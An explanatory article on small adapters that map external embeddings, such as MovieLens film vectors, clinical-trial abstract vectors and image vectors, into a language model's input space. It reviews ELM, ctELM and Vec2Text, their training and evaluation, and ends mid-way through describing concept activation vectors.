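# Mapping external embedding vectors into a language model's input space with small adapters

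## Token embeddings, external embeddings and the adapter between them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It first converts the text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and then computes on them. People can therefore also give it vectors that didn't come from text, such as a recommender system's vector for a film or the vectors an image encoder makes from a photograph. An adapter (also known as a projector or connector) is a small trained function that converts such a vector into one the language model can take as input, in the middle of an ordinary sentence. A user can then ask about the film or photograph in plain language. Engineers use adapters to build chatbots that read images, and researchers use them to find out what information another system's vectors contain.

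### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. A token is usually a word, but it can also be a punctuation mark or a fragment of an uncommon word (Hugging Face, *Transformers documentation*). Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) observe in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that the choice of tokenizer determines how the data will look before a model sees any of it. The set of possible tokens is fixed. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model that many of the experiments use, has 128,256 of them, each with an index number.

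A token's index number carries no meaning, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may have nothing in common. The model therefore keeps a table with one row of numbers per token, called the token embedding, and replaces each index with the matching row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with the older "one-hot" scheme, which represents a word as a list of 128,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. An embedding is much shorter, typically 4,096 numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until they reflect something of how people use the word.

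*Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Embedding Language Model, a language model with an adapter, trained to answer questions about external vectors in its prompt. The paper divides a language model into two parts, E₀ and M₀. E₀ is the lookup table of token embeddings. M₀ is the stack of layers after it, which takes in a sequence of token embeddings and outputs a score for every possible next token. The input space is the space in which the token embeddings lie and from which the first layer of M₀ reads.

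The 128,256 token embeddings are isolated points in that space, and no other point corresponds to a token. M₀ cannot check whether a vector came from the table, because its first layer only multiplies and adds, which works on any list of 4,096 numbers. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models, and its manual page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* states that a model is "not limited" to the embeddings of its own vocabulary. The program accepts any array with one row per position and the right number of columns, though an array of the wrong shape may crash it. It would accept random numbers of the right shape too, so the hard part is getting the model to produce sensible text.

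### Length and direction

Three measurements recur in this field. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 5 for both. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two norms, here 24 / 25 = 0.96. Doubling one vector doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine, which depends only on direction. The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so a value of 0.2 can already indicate some relation.

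### Where domain embeddings come from

A domain embedding is a vector that a separate system makes to represent an entity. Some systems make them from ratings alone. Tennenholtz and colleagues used the MovieLens 25M dataset, in which 162,541 users gave 25 million ratings to 62,423 films, so about one in four hundred possible user-film pairs has a rating. Matrix factorisation gives every user and film a vector, chosen so that the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector is close to the user's rating of that film, where one exists. The dot product then predicts the missing ratings. The variant in their paper alternately fixes one set of vectors and solves for the other. The calculation doesn't use titles, plots or genres, and two films end up close together because similar people liked them.

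Tennenholtz and colleagues made another set of film vectors with a pretrained text encoder. They joined each film's plot descriptions and reviews, ran them through the encoder and averaged the output. Image encoders often return a vector for each patch, a small square of the picture. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses three such encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, trained on images alone.

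The origin of the external embeddings affects how we should interpret results. A resemblance to a language model's space would be much more surprising in vectors derived from ratings or produced by DINOv2 than in vectors from a text encoder, which has already been trained on language.

### The adapter as a function

Two embedding spaces can have the same number of dimensions even if their coordinates don't correspond. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of tokens shared by Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, two language models that both use 2,560 numbers per token. The average cosine between the two embeddings of the same token was −0.0008, about what unrelated directions give. Copying vectors directly from one model to the other therefore doesn't work, even though both are language models.

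An adapter is a function f that takes a domain embedding w with n numbers and returns a vector with d numbers, where d is the width of the input space. The simplest kind is a linear map:

f(w) = Aw + b

Here A is a matrix with d rows and n columns, and b is a list of d constants. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in w, plus a constant. A two-layer network puts a nonlinear step between two such maps:

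f(w) = A₂ σ(A₁w + b₁) + b₂

The function σ acts on each number separately. One common choice keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. *ctELM* (2026), a system for describing clinical trials from their embeddings, has an adapter of this form. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a similar adapter in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, but normalise w before applying the first matrix.

Suppose w has 1,024 numbers and the input space has 4,096 dimensions. The linear map needs 4,096 × 1,024 weights and 4,096 constants, or 4,198,400 parameters. A two-layer network with a hidden layer of 4,096 units needs 20,979,712 parameters, and one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units needs 5,248,000. Some designs give an entity more than one position in the prompt. The adapter in *Rep2Text* (2025) outputs one long vector, which the system splits into several token-sized pieces.

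A linear map's outputs all lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional input space. Unlike a two-layer network, a linear map is also guaranteed to preserve averages, so the midpoint between two films' embeddings maps to the midpoint between their mapped vectors.

A toy case shows the whole procedure. Let the film's embedding be w = (2, −1), let the input space have three dimensions, and let A have the rows (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 2), with b = (0, 0.5, 1). The three weighted sums are

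- 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2
- 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0
- −1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = −4

and adding b gives f(w) = (2, 0.5, −3). This vector goes into the prompt "Summarise the film …" where the title would stand.

| Position | Content | Origin of the vector | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise | lookup in E₀ | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| 2 | the | lookup in E₀ | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | film | lookup in E₀ | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
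| 4 | the film in question | adapter | (2, 0.5, −3) |

M₀ receives four rows of three numbers. In practice, the software puts a placeholder token at position 4, then replaces that token's embedding with the adapter's output.

The film's vector in the table has a norm of about 3.64, while the three token embeddings have a norm of 1. The same mismatch occurs with real adapters, and its size depends on the model. Kielian and colleagues measured six models and found that the average norm of a token embedding ranged from 1.03 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 80.7 in Gemma-2-2B. Their own adapter, which maps speech into a language model's input space, therefore ends with a rescaling step that starts its outputs at the target model's average norm. Training may then change that norm, and a vector can be useful to a language model without having the length of a token embedding. With Qwen2.5, the outputs grew to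 almost 13 times the average, and the model still transcribed the easier test recordings with about 4% of words wrong.

### Training the adapter, and sometimes the model

The adapter begins with arbitrary numbers. Training corrects them by way of the text that comes out at the other end. Each training example consists of a domain embedding, a prompt and a target answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. At every position in the answer the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the next-token loss penalises low probability on the correct one:

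L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, f(w), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A correct token with probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and one with probability 0.25 adds 1.386. The words of the prompt add nothing. The backpropagation algorithm then works backwards from the loss, through M₀, to the vector in position 4 and then to A and b, to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss.

The designer chooses which parameters to train. If the language model is frozen, only the adapter changes. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025), a system that turns embeddings of scientific texts back into sentences, trains its mapping network this way, along with five extra input vectors shared across all examples. The loss doesn't specify where in the input space an entity belongs, so the adapter can map it to any vector that makes the right text probable.

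Training with the language model frozen predates these adapters and at first used no external vectors. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2021, when Li and Liang introduced prefix tuning. They prepended trainable vectors that the rest of the text could attend to, and matched full fine-tuning on text-generation tasks while optimising 0.1% of the parameters. Lester and colleagues then simplified the method to prompt tuning, which trains vectors only at the input, and found that it caught up with full fine-tuning as models grew. Such an input vector, which need not equal any token embedding, is called a soft prompt. A single soft prompt can noticeably change a model's behaviour. *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations* (Tavares, Semedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one for Llama-3.1 8B raised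 the model's score for summarising news articles from 22.47 to 33.81, on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. That soft prompt is the same for every article, whereas an adapter computes a new one for each entity.

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the language model as well as the adapter. Tennenholtz and colleagues first train the adapter alone, until its output is of some use to M₀, and then train the other weights too. They report that training did not converge without the first stage. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the model by training fewer parameters. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the length of the thin matrices' shorter side) is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The table below compares the options for Llama-3.1 8B, with the LoRA figure from Tavares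 and colleagues.

| What training changes | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One soft prompt | 4,096 |
| Linear adapter from 1,024 dimensions | 4.2 million |
| Two-layer adapter, 4,096 in the middle | 21 million |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 23 million |
| The whole table E₀ | 525 million |
| The whole model | 8 billion |

How the language model is trained affects how much information a system appears to extract from a vector. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of questions about pictures, with each picture given to the model as a single vector. In an early trial for the benchmark, a small language model scored 57.01 with full fine-tuning and 37.96 with LoRA. Both runs used the same picture vectors, but they also used the same learning rate. LoRA often needs a higher one, so the true gap may be smaller.

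### Three explanations of success

There are three possible explanations for why an adapter with only a few million parameters is enough to connect two separately trained systems. More than one may be true of the same system.

According to the similar-geometry explanation, separately trained spaces arrange meanings in similar ways, so the adapter mostly needs to rotate and stretch one space to fit the other. This draws on the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) summarises it, models with very different training data converge on a shared representation of reality, so if a vision model encodes two pictures similarly, a language model encodes their captions similarly too. If this is why adapters work, a linear map should perform about as well as a deeper network, need only a modest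 number of examples to fit, and work on entities outside the training set.

Studies disagree about how much geometry the models share. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the internal directions that push a model towards a given word or image class. It finds that those of language and vision models mostly agree up to a rotation, which is close to what a linear adapter would need. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that, once its similarity scores are calibrated, larger models agree on which items are neighbours but show little sign of converging in overall layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds that agreement drops steeply as the comparison requires a closer match in distances. Shared neighbourhoods alone would not ensure that one matrix could align two whole spaces.

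The flexible-decoder explanation does not require the external embedding space to resemble the language model's input space. On this view, a language model can be made to produce the right text for almost any vector that differs from the others, and training only has to find which vector goes with which text. Evidence for this comes from *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025). They froze Llama-3.1 8B, placed one trainable vector before a text, and adjusted that vector until the model reproduced the text with 99% of tokens correct. This worked for up to 1,568 tokens from a book, and for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, where a shared arrangement of meanings could not have helped. If adapters work in the same way, a large enough adapter would still learn the films it trained on even if the vectors were shuffled among the films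 before training. It would fail on new films, because the shuffled pairings have no pattern that applies to them.

In that experiment, each vector came from its own long search, whereas an adapter has to produce one in a single step. The reproduction is also fragile, despite the 99% figure. Tarasov and colleagues found that the few errors cluster on the first two tokens, so when Llama-3.1 8B had to generate from the vector without being corrected along the way, it recovered 0.4% of the text. A stricter procedure gave perfect reproduction of 1,438 tokens on average. But putting such a vector in the prompt lowered the model's scores on other tasks, even when the original text was still there. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model in a brittle way and holds little that the model can use for anything besides reproducing the text.

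Another explanation is that much of the output comes from the language model's prior and depends little on the vector. Most film descriptions have a lot in common, so a language model can write a plausible one without information about a particular film. In the book experiment, the trained vector supplied about 4,900 bits of information for book text and about 4,500 for random words, by Kuratov and colleagues' measure. Yet the model reproduced twice as many tokens of the book, because it could also use its own knowledge of English. If adapters mostly work like this, swapping in another entity's vector should lower performance only slightly. On Li and colleagues' picture questions, the swap lowered the score from 32.92 to 21.13, so nearly two thirds of the score did not depend on having the right picture.

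*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a related warning about methods that use one model to put another's internal vectors into words. On a standard set of factual questions, the better of two such methods answered 64% correctly with Llama 3. The same model also scored 64% when it saw only the original text, without the vectors.

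Similar geometry between the external embedding space and the model's input space could explain good answers about entities outside the training set, but so could other things. The adapter could have learned a regular code from many examples that a flexible decoder can interpret, and a generic description of a thriller will fit many thrillers that were not in the training set. Kielian and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for a linear map they trained between the input spaces of two language models. They used paired data and trained the map through the receiving model, so its success does not by itself show that the two spaces are related.

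## Adapters trained on descriptions of real entities

To train an adapter, researchers need entities that have both a vector and a text. Tennenholtz and colleagues at Google Research used films for the original Embedding Language Model (ELM), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. A group at Yale has since built ELMs for clinical trials, and then for the conclusions of three million biomedical papers. These systems write fluent and mostly relevant text about entities outside their training data, but it is harder to establish how much of that text comes from the vector.

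### Film vectors and their target texts

Tennenholtz and colleagues trained two models on the MovieLens data. One describes films from the text encoder's vectors, which they call semantic embeddings. The other describes people from the rating-based vectors, which they call behavioural embeddings.

The film model learned 24 tasks. Nineteen concern a single film, such as summarising the plot, writing a negative review, pitching the film to a producer or retelling it as a scarier story. The other five concern a pair of films, so their prompts contain two vectors. MovieLens has no texts of this kind, so PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, wrote them. A typical prompt was "Write a long negative review for the movie Mayerling (1936)", followed by an instruction not to use the film's name. ELM was then trained to produce PaLM's review from the same request, with the film's vector in place of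 the title and no other information about the film.

PaLM 2-L received only the film's title, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training. For obscure films, it had learned little. *The Mark of Cain* (2000) is a documentary about the tattoos of Russian prisoners, but PaLM's "funnier version" is a story about the biblical Cain and Abel. *Houston, We Have a Problem!* (2016) is a mock documentary about a Yugoslav space programme, but PaLM's output recommends it for its interviews with the Apollo 13 astronauts.

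The film vectors probably depend on PaLM as well. MovieLens lacks the plot descriptions and reviews the encoder needed, and Tennenholtz and colleagues say they enriched it with a large amount of text from PaLM 2-L. If the encoder worked from that text, the vector encodes one PaLM text about a film and the target is another about the same film. ELM would then score well for repeating PaLM's mistakes. The task would also be easier than it looks, because recovering a text from its embedding is easier than describing a film from independent information.

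ELM combined PaLM 2-XS, a much smaller relative of PaLM 2-L, with a two-layer adapter. The team trained only the adapter for the first 20,000 steps, then every weight in the system for the next 300,000. Each step used 32 examples, and the whole run made about seven passes through the data. That implies roughly 1.4 million examples, close to the 1.5 million that 24 texts for each of 62,423 films would give. The team kept 1,000 examples for testing.

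For the model that describes people, PaLM 2-L wrote each user's profile. It was given five films that the user had rated highly and five that the user had rated poorly, and it listed, in ten points, the characteristics of someone with those tastes. The average MovieLens user rated about 154 films, so a profile reflects a small part of what went into the user's vector. Many of the points would also suit almost anyone, such as "They prefer movies with a strong plot and well-developed characters."

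### Semantic and behavioural consistency

Tennenholtz and colleagues wanted a score that would also work for vectors with no real entity behind them, where there is no correct text to compare with. Their solution, semantic consistency, turns the generated text back into a vector:

SC(o, w) = d(P(o), w)

Here o is the generated text, w is the vector in the prompt, P is the encoder that converts text into vectors, and d is the similarity measure, here cosine. For real entities, the team in practice compared the output's embedding with the target text's embedding. When the task is to compare two films, there is no single input vector, so the output can only be scored against the target text.

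Behavioural consistency measures whether someone could predict people's ratings from the generated text:

BC(o, u) = RankingScore(R, ρ(o))

R is user u's actual ranking of a set of films, and ρ(o) is the ranking that a separate program produces from the generated profile alone. RankingScore can be any measure of agreement between two rankings. One option is Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a film's two ranks and n is the number of films. Suppose a user gave four films 5, 4, 2 and 1 stars, and the program swaps the middle two. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. To score a text about a film, the program ranks users by how much they are predicted to like the film.

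Both measures rely on the encoder that made the film vectors given to ELM. Semantic consistency uses it to convert ELM's output into a vector, and behavioural consistency uses it as the ranking program. If some feature of a text, such as a character's name or a date, barely affects the encoder's vectors, ELM can get that feature wrong with almost no drop in its score. Tennenholtz and colleagues also work out how to train ELM by reinforcement learning with consistency as the reward, which would make the problem worse because training would favour whatever the encoder responds to.

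Another weakness of behavioural consistency is that it counts a film the user hasn't rated as zero stars. If the films are drawn at random from the whole catalogue, a given user will have rated an average of 0.25 films per set of 100. Nearly all of the "actual" ranking would then be ties at zero, which are very weak evidence of the user's taste.

### Results on held-out films

The team also asked 100 people to judge 40 outputs for each task, all about films outside the training data. The raters saw the film's plot and used a five-point scale to say how strongly they agreed that the output was consistent with the plot, was coherent, and did what the task required. The team rescaled the answers to run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so 0.5 is neutral. The table covers eight of the 24 tasks.

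| Task | Semantic consistency | Behavioural consistency | Fits the plot | Coherent | Does the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch to a producer | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Summary | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Neutral review | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Funnier version | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Sadder version | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Similarities and differences, random pair | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
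| Differences, neighbouring pair | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Common features, neighbouring pair | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Most of the human ratings are high. The model clearly failed at one task, listing three similarities and three differences between two random films, where the average rater disagreed with all three statements. Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute the lower scores on two-film tasks to the difficulty of handling two vectors at once. But listing common features also involves two vectors, and raters gave that task 0.93.

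The choice of pairs may explain the contrast. For common features, the team paired each film with a near neighbour in the embedding space. Neighbours tend to share a genre and a period, so a general answer is usually correct. In a sample answer, PaLM described *Broken* (2012) and *Starred Up* (2013) as British dramas from the 2010s. ELM did badly at comparing two random films, which requires specific information about each.

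The automatic scores don't reflect this failure. The random-pair task has a semantic consistency of 0.86, while the common-features task, which raters liked, has the lowest at 0.77. Across the 24 tasks, the correlation between semantic consistency and the raters' plot scores is only about 0.34, so a high semantic consistency can't replace a human judgement that the text is right.

A sample rating form for *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* shows what ELM tends to preserve. In the film, a human detective helps a cartoon rabbit accused of murder, and a corrupt judge plans to destroy all cartoon characters. In the funnier version on the form, a crime boss called Egghead forces a kidnapped scientist to build a weapon that could destroy the city, until a rabbit, a fox and a bear stop him. This version keeps the animals, the crime and the villain's plan for mass destruction, but replaces the detective,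 the false accusation and the judge with a stock adventure plot. The kind of film seems to have come from the vector, and the story from the language model's prior.

### Real reviews of real products

Tennenholtz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1.5 million items of clothing, shoes and jewellery from Amazon. This version depends much less on PaLM, because the product descriptions and the positive, negative and neutral reviews came from Amazon, and PaLM 2-L wrote only the endorsements and user profiles. On 1,000 test examples, semantic consistency for the five product tasks ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, and the main human ratings ranged from 0.70 to 0.94.

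This time the raters also judged genuine reviews. A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without that comparison. The statement in the table is that a review could reasonably appear for the product.

| Type of review | Written by ELM | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Negative | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neutral | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Tennenholtz and colleagues note with some surprise that ELM's texts often do better than the real data. However, a generic text can do well on this question. Real customers mention odd details and contradict the product description, whereas a review saying that the socks are soft and fit well would suit almost any pair. The comparison shows that the output is as plausible as a real review, which a language model could achieve with very little information from the vector.

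One of the forms for product descriptions is better evidence. It presents a genuine description and a generated one, and both are of a slim men's wallet with card slots, an ID window and a place for cash. A language model would be unlikely to arrive at those details by chance. (The title on the form is that of a women's watch, evidently through a mix-up.)

The Amazon user profiles could be the most informative task, because no other task with held-out scores used vectors that came from ratings alone. MovieLens users appear only in the paper's charts of averaged and shifted vectors. The Amazon profiles scored 0.87 for behavioural consistency, and raters gave them between 0.75 and 0.84. But the training targets were poor. In one example, the same review of a hat appears as both the user's positive and negative review, and the resulting profile includes a shoe size that the review never mentions.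 A model trained on such targets learns to write likely statements about shoppers, whether or not the vector supports them.

### Clinical trials

The Google team released neither ELM's code nor its language model. *ctELM*, which a group at Yale School of Medicine published in January 2026, is the first open-source version. It describes randomised clinical trials and was trained on 190,654 biomedical abstracts from PubMed. The encoder bge-large-en-v1.5 turns each abstract into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a two-layer adapter maps that vector into the input space of Llama-3.1-8B.

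ctELM has five tasks instead of 24. It reconstructs the whole abstract, writes one section of it, summarises it in plain language, lists five things that two trials have in common, or lists five differences between them. For the first two tasks the target is the researchers' own text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the targets for the other three, but it worked from the abstracts themselves, so it had less need to guess than PaLM did with film titles. Two physicians who didn't know the origin of each text found its plain-language summaries about as good as those by human experts.

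Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, also reconstructs text from its embedding, so the Yale group used it as their baseline. It has two language models, an inverter and a corrector. The inverter writes a first guess at the text from the vector. The encoder embeds that guess, and the corrector compares the result with the target vector and rewrites the guess to bring the two closer together. This step can run many times. Its reconstructions of short passages are often very accurate, but the published models were trained on texts of at most 128 tokens, and the abstracts average 304. The Yale group therefore also trained Vec2Text on longer texts, and tried embedding each section of an abstract separately and joining the results.

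| System | Vectors per abstract | Semantic consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text as published | one | 0.70 |
| Vec2Text, further trained on whole abstracts | one | 0.77 |
| Vec2Text, section by section | one per section | 0.82 |
| Vec2Text, section by section, further trained | one per section | 0.82 |
| ctELM, 190,000 examples, reconstruction only | one | 0.83 |
| ctELM, 1.2 million examples, five tasks, best run | one | 0.87 |
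| Same design with Gemma 3 1B | one | 0.76 |
| Same design with Gemma 3 4B | one | 0.79 |

The gap between 0.87 and 0.82 understates ctELM's advantage in one respect, because the section-by-section versions of Vec2Text had several vectors for each abstract and ctELM had one. With a single vector, Vec2Text reached 0.77.

Much of ctELM's lead over Vec2Text may, however, come from Llama-3.1-8B's greater ability to write medical abstracts. Vec2Text uses T5, an older model with far fewer parameters, and the ctELM paper acknowledges that this makes Vec2Text an imperfect baseline. When the Yale group replaced Llama with smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 family, the scores fell below 0.82. Even a version of Gemma with further biomedical training reached only 0.81.

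The choice of encoder made less difference. With the same training, bge-large gave 0.86 and gte-large, a general-purpose encoder of similar size, gave 0.83. A smaller encoder specialised in biomedicine gave 0.81.

A separate test asked whether the reconstructions described the right trial. In G-Eval, a method that uses a language model as a judge, the judge compared the medical condition, study design, treatment and patients in each output with those in the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, ctELM scored 0.34 for consistency with the original and 0.92 for fluency. The best version of Vec2Text scored 0.26 and 0.29. The Yale group then examined 25 outputs by hand and found several recurring errors:

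- The drug telithromycin became clarithromycin, another antibiotic for pneumonia.
- A trial with 463 patients became one with 1,000, and "176 eyes of 152 patients" became 100 eyes from 50 patients.
- A study with three groups of participants lost one of them.
- "Daily interruption of sedation" became "daily sedation", which is nearly the opposite.

These errors are consistent with a fairly informative vector and a language model with a strong prior. The outputs usually name the right condition and drug class, which the model couldn't guess without the vector. When ctELM gets an exact number wrong, it writes a round, typical one.

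Semantic consistency is a lenient score. Vec2Text's outputs average 0.82 even though they include phrases such as "resected apnea" and "after initial cigarette-dosing". By the paper's definition, the score uses the bge encoder, which also provides ctELM's vectors. Replacing one antibiotic with a similar one hardly changes the direction of the embedding, although it makes the abstract describe a different trial.

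The abstracts are still convincing. When GPT-4o compared a real abstract with one that ctELM had generated from another trial's vector, it picked the generated one as real 39% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%. For abstracts generated by Vec2Text, it was about 1%.

### One training stage or two

Tennenholtz and colleagues call their two-stage training "essential" for ELM to converge and demonstrate this with a toy task. Each domain embedding consists of two numbers, and the model should output the word "one" for (1, 0) and "two" for (0, 1). The prompt contains no other text, and the test examples are identical to the training examples.

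When every weight was trainable from the start, the model still gave the same word for both vectors after more than 100,000 steps, so it was right half the time. When the adapter was trained alone first, the system solved the task in under 1,000 steps.

Their explanation is that a new adapter's output starts far from the region of the input space that the language model can use, and the adapter needs many updates to get there. The failure may also occur because ignoring the vector is easier to learn than using it. The language model can reduce its loss to 0.69, far below that of an untrained model, by adjusting its own weights to give "one" and "two" a probability of 0.5 each, whatever the vector is. The adapter's output then has little effect on the loss, so the adapter gets almost no training signal. If the language model is frozen, only the adapter can reduce the loss. However, a learning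 rate that is too high for a pretrained model could cause the same failure, so the toy task doesn't prove that the order of training is the cause.

*ctELM* disputes the claim. Its authors compared three schedules on the reconstruction task:

| Schedule | 190,000 examples, three tasks | 1.2 million examples, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, one pass | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| One stage, two passes | 0.84 | 0.87 |
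| Adapter first, then adapter and model together | 0.86 | 0.87 |

All three schedules converged. The two-stage schedule goes through the data twice, once in each stage, so it should be compared with two passes of one-stage training. On the smaller dataset, training the adapter first added 0.02. With 2,500 test abstracts, that gap is too large to be explained by the choice of abstracts, although repeating the training might give a different gap. On the larger dataset, the advantage disappeared. The Yale group therefore used one-stage training with a single pass for its other experiments. A single pass took 13 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 26 hours for two.

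Even the gain on the smaller dataset may not come from the order of training. In the adapter-only stage, the learning rate was 0.001, twenty times higher than in the other runs. The adapter's weights have to change more than the pretrained model's, so the adapter may simply benefit from larger steps. A one-stage run with a higher learning rate for only the adapter would test this.

The original ELM changes every weight in the language model, while ctELM uses LoRA with rank 16, and only on the weights that compute queries and keys. These determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position. The weights that determine what information passes between positions stay fixed, as does the table of token embeddings. The dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B imply about 6.8 million trainable parameters in the language model and 10.5 million in the adapter. With so few trainable parameters,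 the language model may be less able to learn to produce answers that don't depend on the vector.

But full fine-tuning in one stage can also work. For their benchmark of questions about pictures, Li and colleagues trained a new adapter and all the weights of a small language model together from the start. Swapping the pictures lowered the model's score, which showed that it had learned to use the vectors. The adapter's input normalisation or the 738,000 varied conversations in the training data might help to prevent the collapse seen in the toy task. Training the adapter first is therefore best seen as a precaution that helps in some settings, especially with little data.

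The dispute also matters for the three explanations of success. After 300,000 steps in which every weight could change, ELM's language model is no longer the one that learned from text alone. It may have learned to interpret whatever the adapter produces, so ELM's success is weak evidence about whether film vectors and token embeddings had similar arrangements beforehand. ctELM is a somewhat better test because far less of its language model changed, but the model still had 1.2 million examples from which it could have learned to interpret the adapter's output.

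This code seems to carry over from one task to another. With the total fixed at 190,000 examples, ctELM scored 0.83 on reconstruction whether all of the examples or only a fifth were reconstructions. Training on summaries and comparisons seems to have helped it read the vectors as much as the reconstructions they replaced would have.

### Pictures, three million conclusions and the limits of one corpus

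Li and colleagues use a design much like ELM's, but to compare encoders. They also find that exact details, such as the names and figures that ctELM loses, are harder to recover from a picture's vector than general information. A language model given one vector per picture from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding encoder scored 61.67 on questions about ordinary photographs, 23.67 on text within photographs, and 13.42 on documents such as forms and charts. A model that received the image itself scored between 81 and 86 on all three.

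The size of the vector isn't the main obstacle. When the larger version of the encoder received the question along with the picture, its score on documents rose from 13.88 to 55.64, with a vector of the same length. Some of the gain may come from differences in training, and the encoder may have worked out part of the answer itself. Still, a single vector can evidently convey a specific figure if the encoder's input or training leads it to include that figure. Training an encoder to place similar items close together does little to make it preserve details such as the number of patients in a trial.

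*Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (Chang, Ondov and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest ELM so far, built by the Yale group and colleagues elsewhere. They trained Llama-3-8B to reconstruct the conclusions of about three million biomedical papers from their vectors, building on CoreELM, an open-source framework that the ctELM team presented in July 2026. The system has a single task, uses the same encoder as ctELM, and again combines a two-layer adapter with LoRA on the query and key weights. It is designed to generate hypotheses from vectors shifted towards more recent research.

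Chang and colleagues add a baseline that the film and trial experiments lack. They sorted the conclusions into 407 subject areas and calculated the average cosine similarity between randomly paired conclusions within each area. If a generated text is no closer to its source than a random conclusion on the same subject, the system has conveyed only the subject. They use this baseline to decide how far they can shift a vector, but it would be just as useful for judging reconstructions. ctELM's 0.87 would be much easier to interpret alongside the average score for two different trials of treatments for the same disease.

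Each of these adapters works with one encoder and has been shown to work on one kind of text. *ctELM* describes ELMs as "corpus- and task-specific" and leaves open whether its own would work on full medical papers or clinical notes, let alone texts from other fields. Chang and colleagues trained a new system for conclusions, even though most of ctELM's training abstracts contain one. They also wanted an older language model to test its hypotheses on later papers, which alone would have required a new adapter.

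Testing ctELM on other kinds of text would help to separate these explanations. The bge encoder places clinical trials, news stories and recipes in the same space. If ctELM's adapter works because that space and Llama's input space are arranged similarly, ctELM should turn a recipe's vector into text that is at least roughly appropriate. If ctELM has learned a mapping specific to clinical trials, or relies heavily on what trial abstracts usually contain, it would probably turn the same vector into an abstract about a randomised trial of diet.

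## Averages and shifted vectors that describe fictitious entities

An adapter accepts any vector of the right length, even one that belongs to no real film or trial. For example, a user can average the vectors of two films and ask for the plot of the result. Tennenholtz and colleagues had a commercial use in mind. A recommender system may predict a large audience for a film at a point in its embedding space where no film exists, and a studio would want to know what that film is. *ctELM* suggests looking for ideas for new trials in the same way. These vectors are a demanding test because nobody has written text for them, which also makes the output hard to check.

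### How to make a vector for something that does not exist

Interpolation takes a weighted average of two real vectors u and v:

w = (1 − t)u + tv

With t = 0.5, w is the midpoint. With t = 0.1, it is close to u.

The other method starts from one real entity and moves it in a direction that stands for an attribute. Kim and colleagues introduced such directions, called concept activation vectors (CAVs), in 2018 to explain the predictions of image classifiers. The Yale group made one for the sex of a trial's participants in four steps:

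1. They searched PubMed for trials published in 2024 that had enrolled only men or only women, and excluded conditions such as prostate cancer that affect one sex. They kept 25 trials of each kind.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each abstract with the sex of the participants reversed, which made 100 abstracts in matched pairs. Without this step, if the men's trials happened to include more sports injuries, the direction would have mixed sex with injury.
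3. They embedded the abstracts and fitted a linear support vector machine. This classifier finds weights v and a constant b such that v·x + b is positive for one group and negative for the other, with the widest possible gap between them. The CAV is v. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups, so moving along it raises the score fastest.
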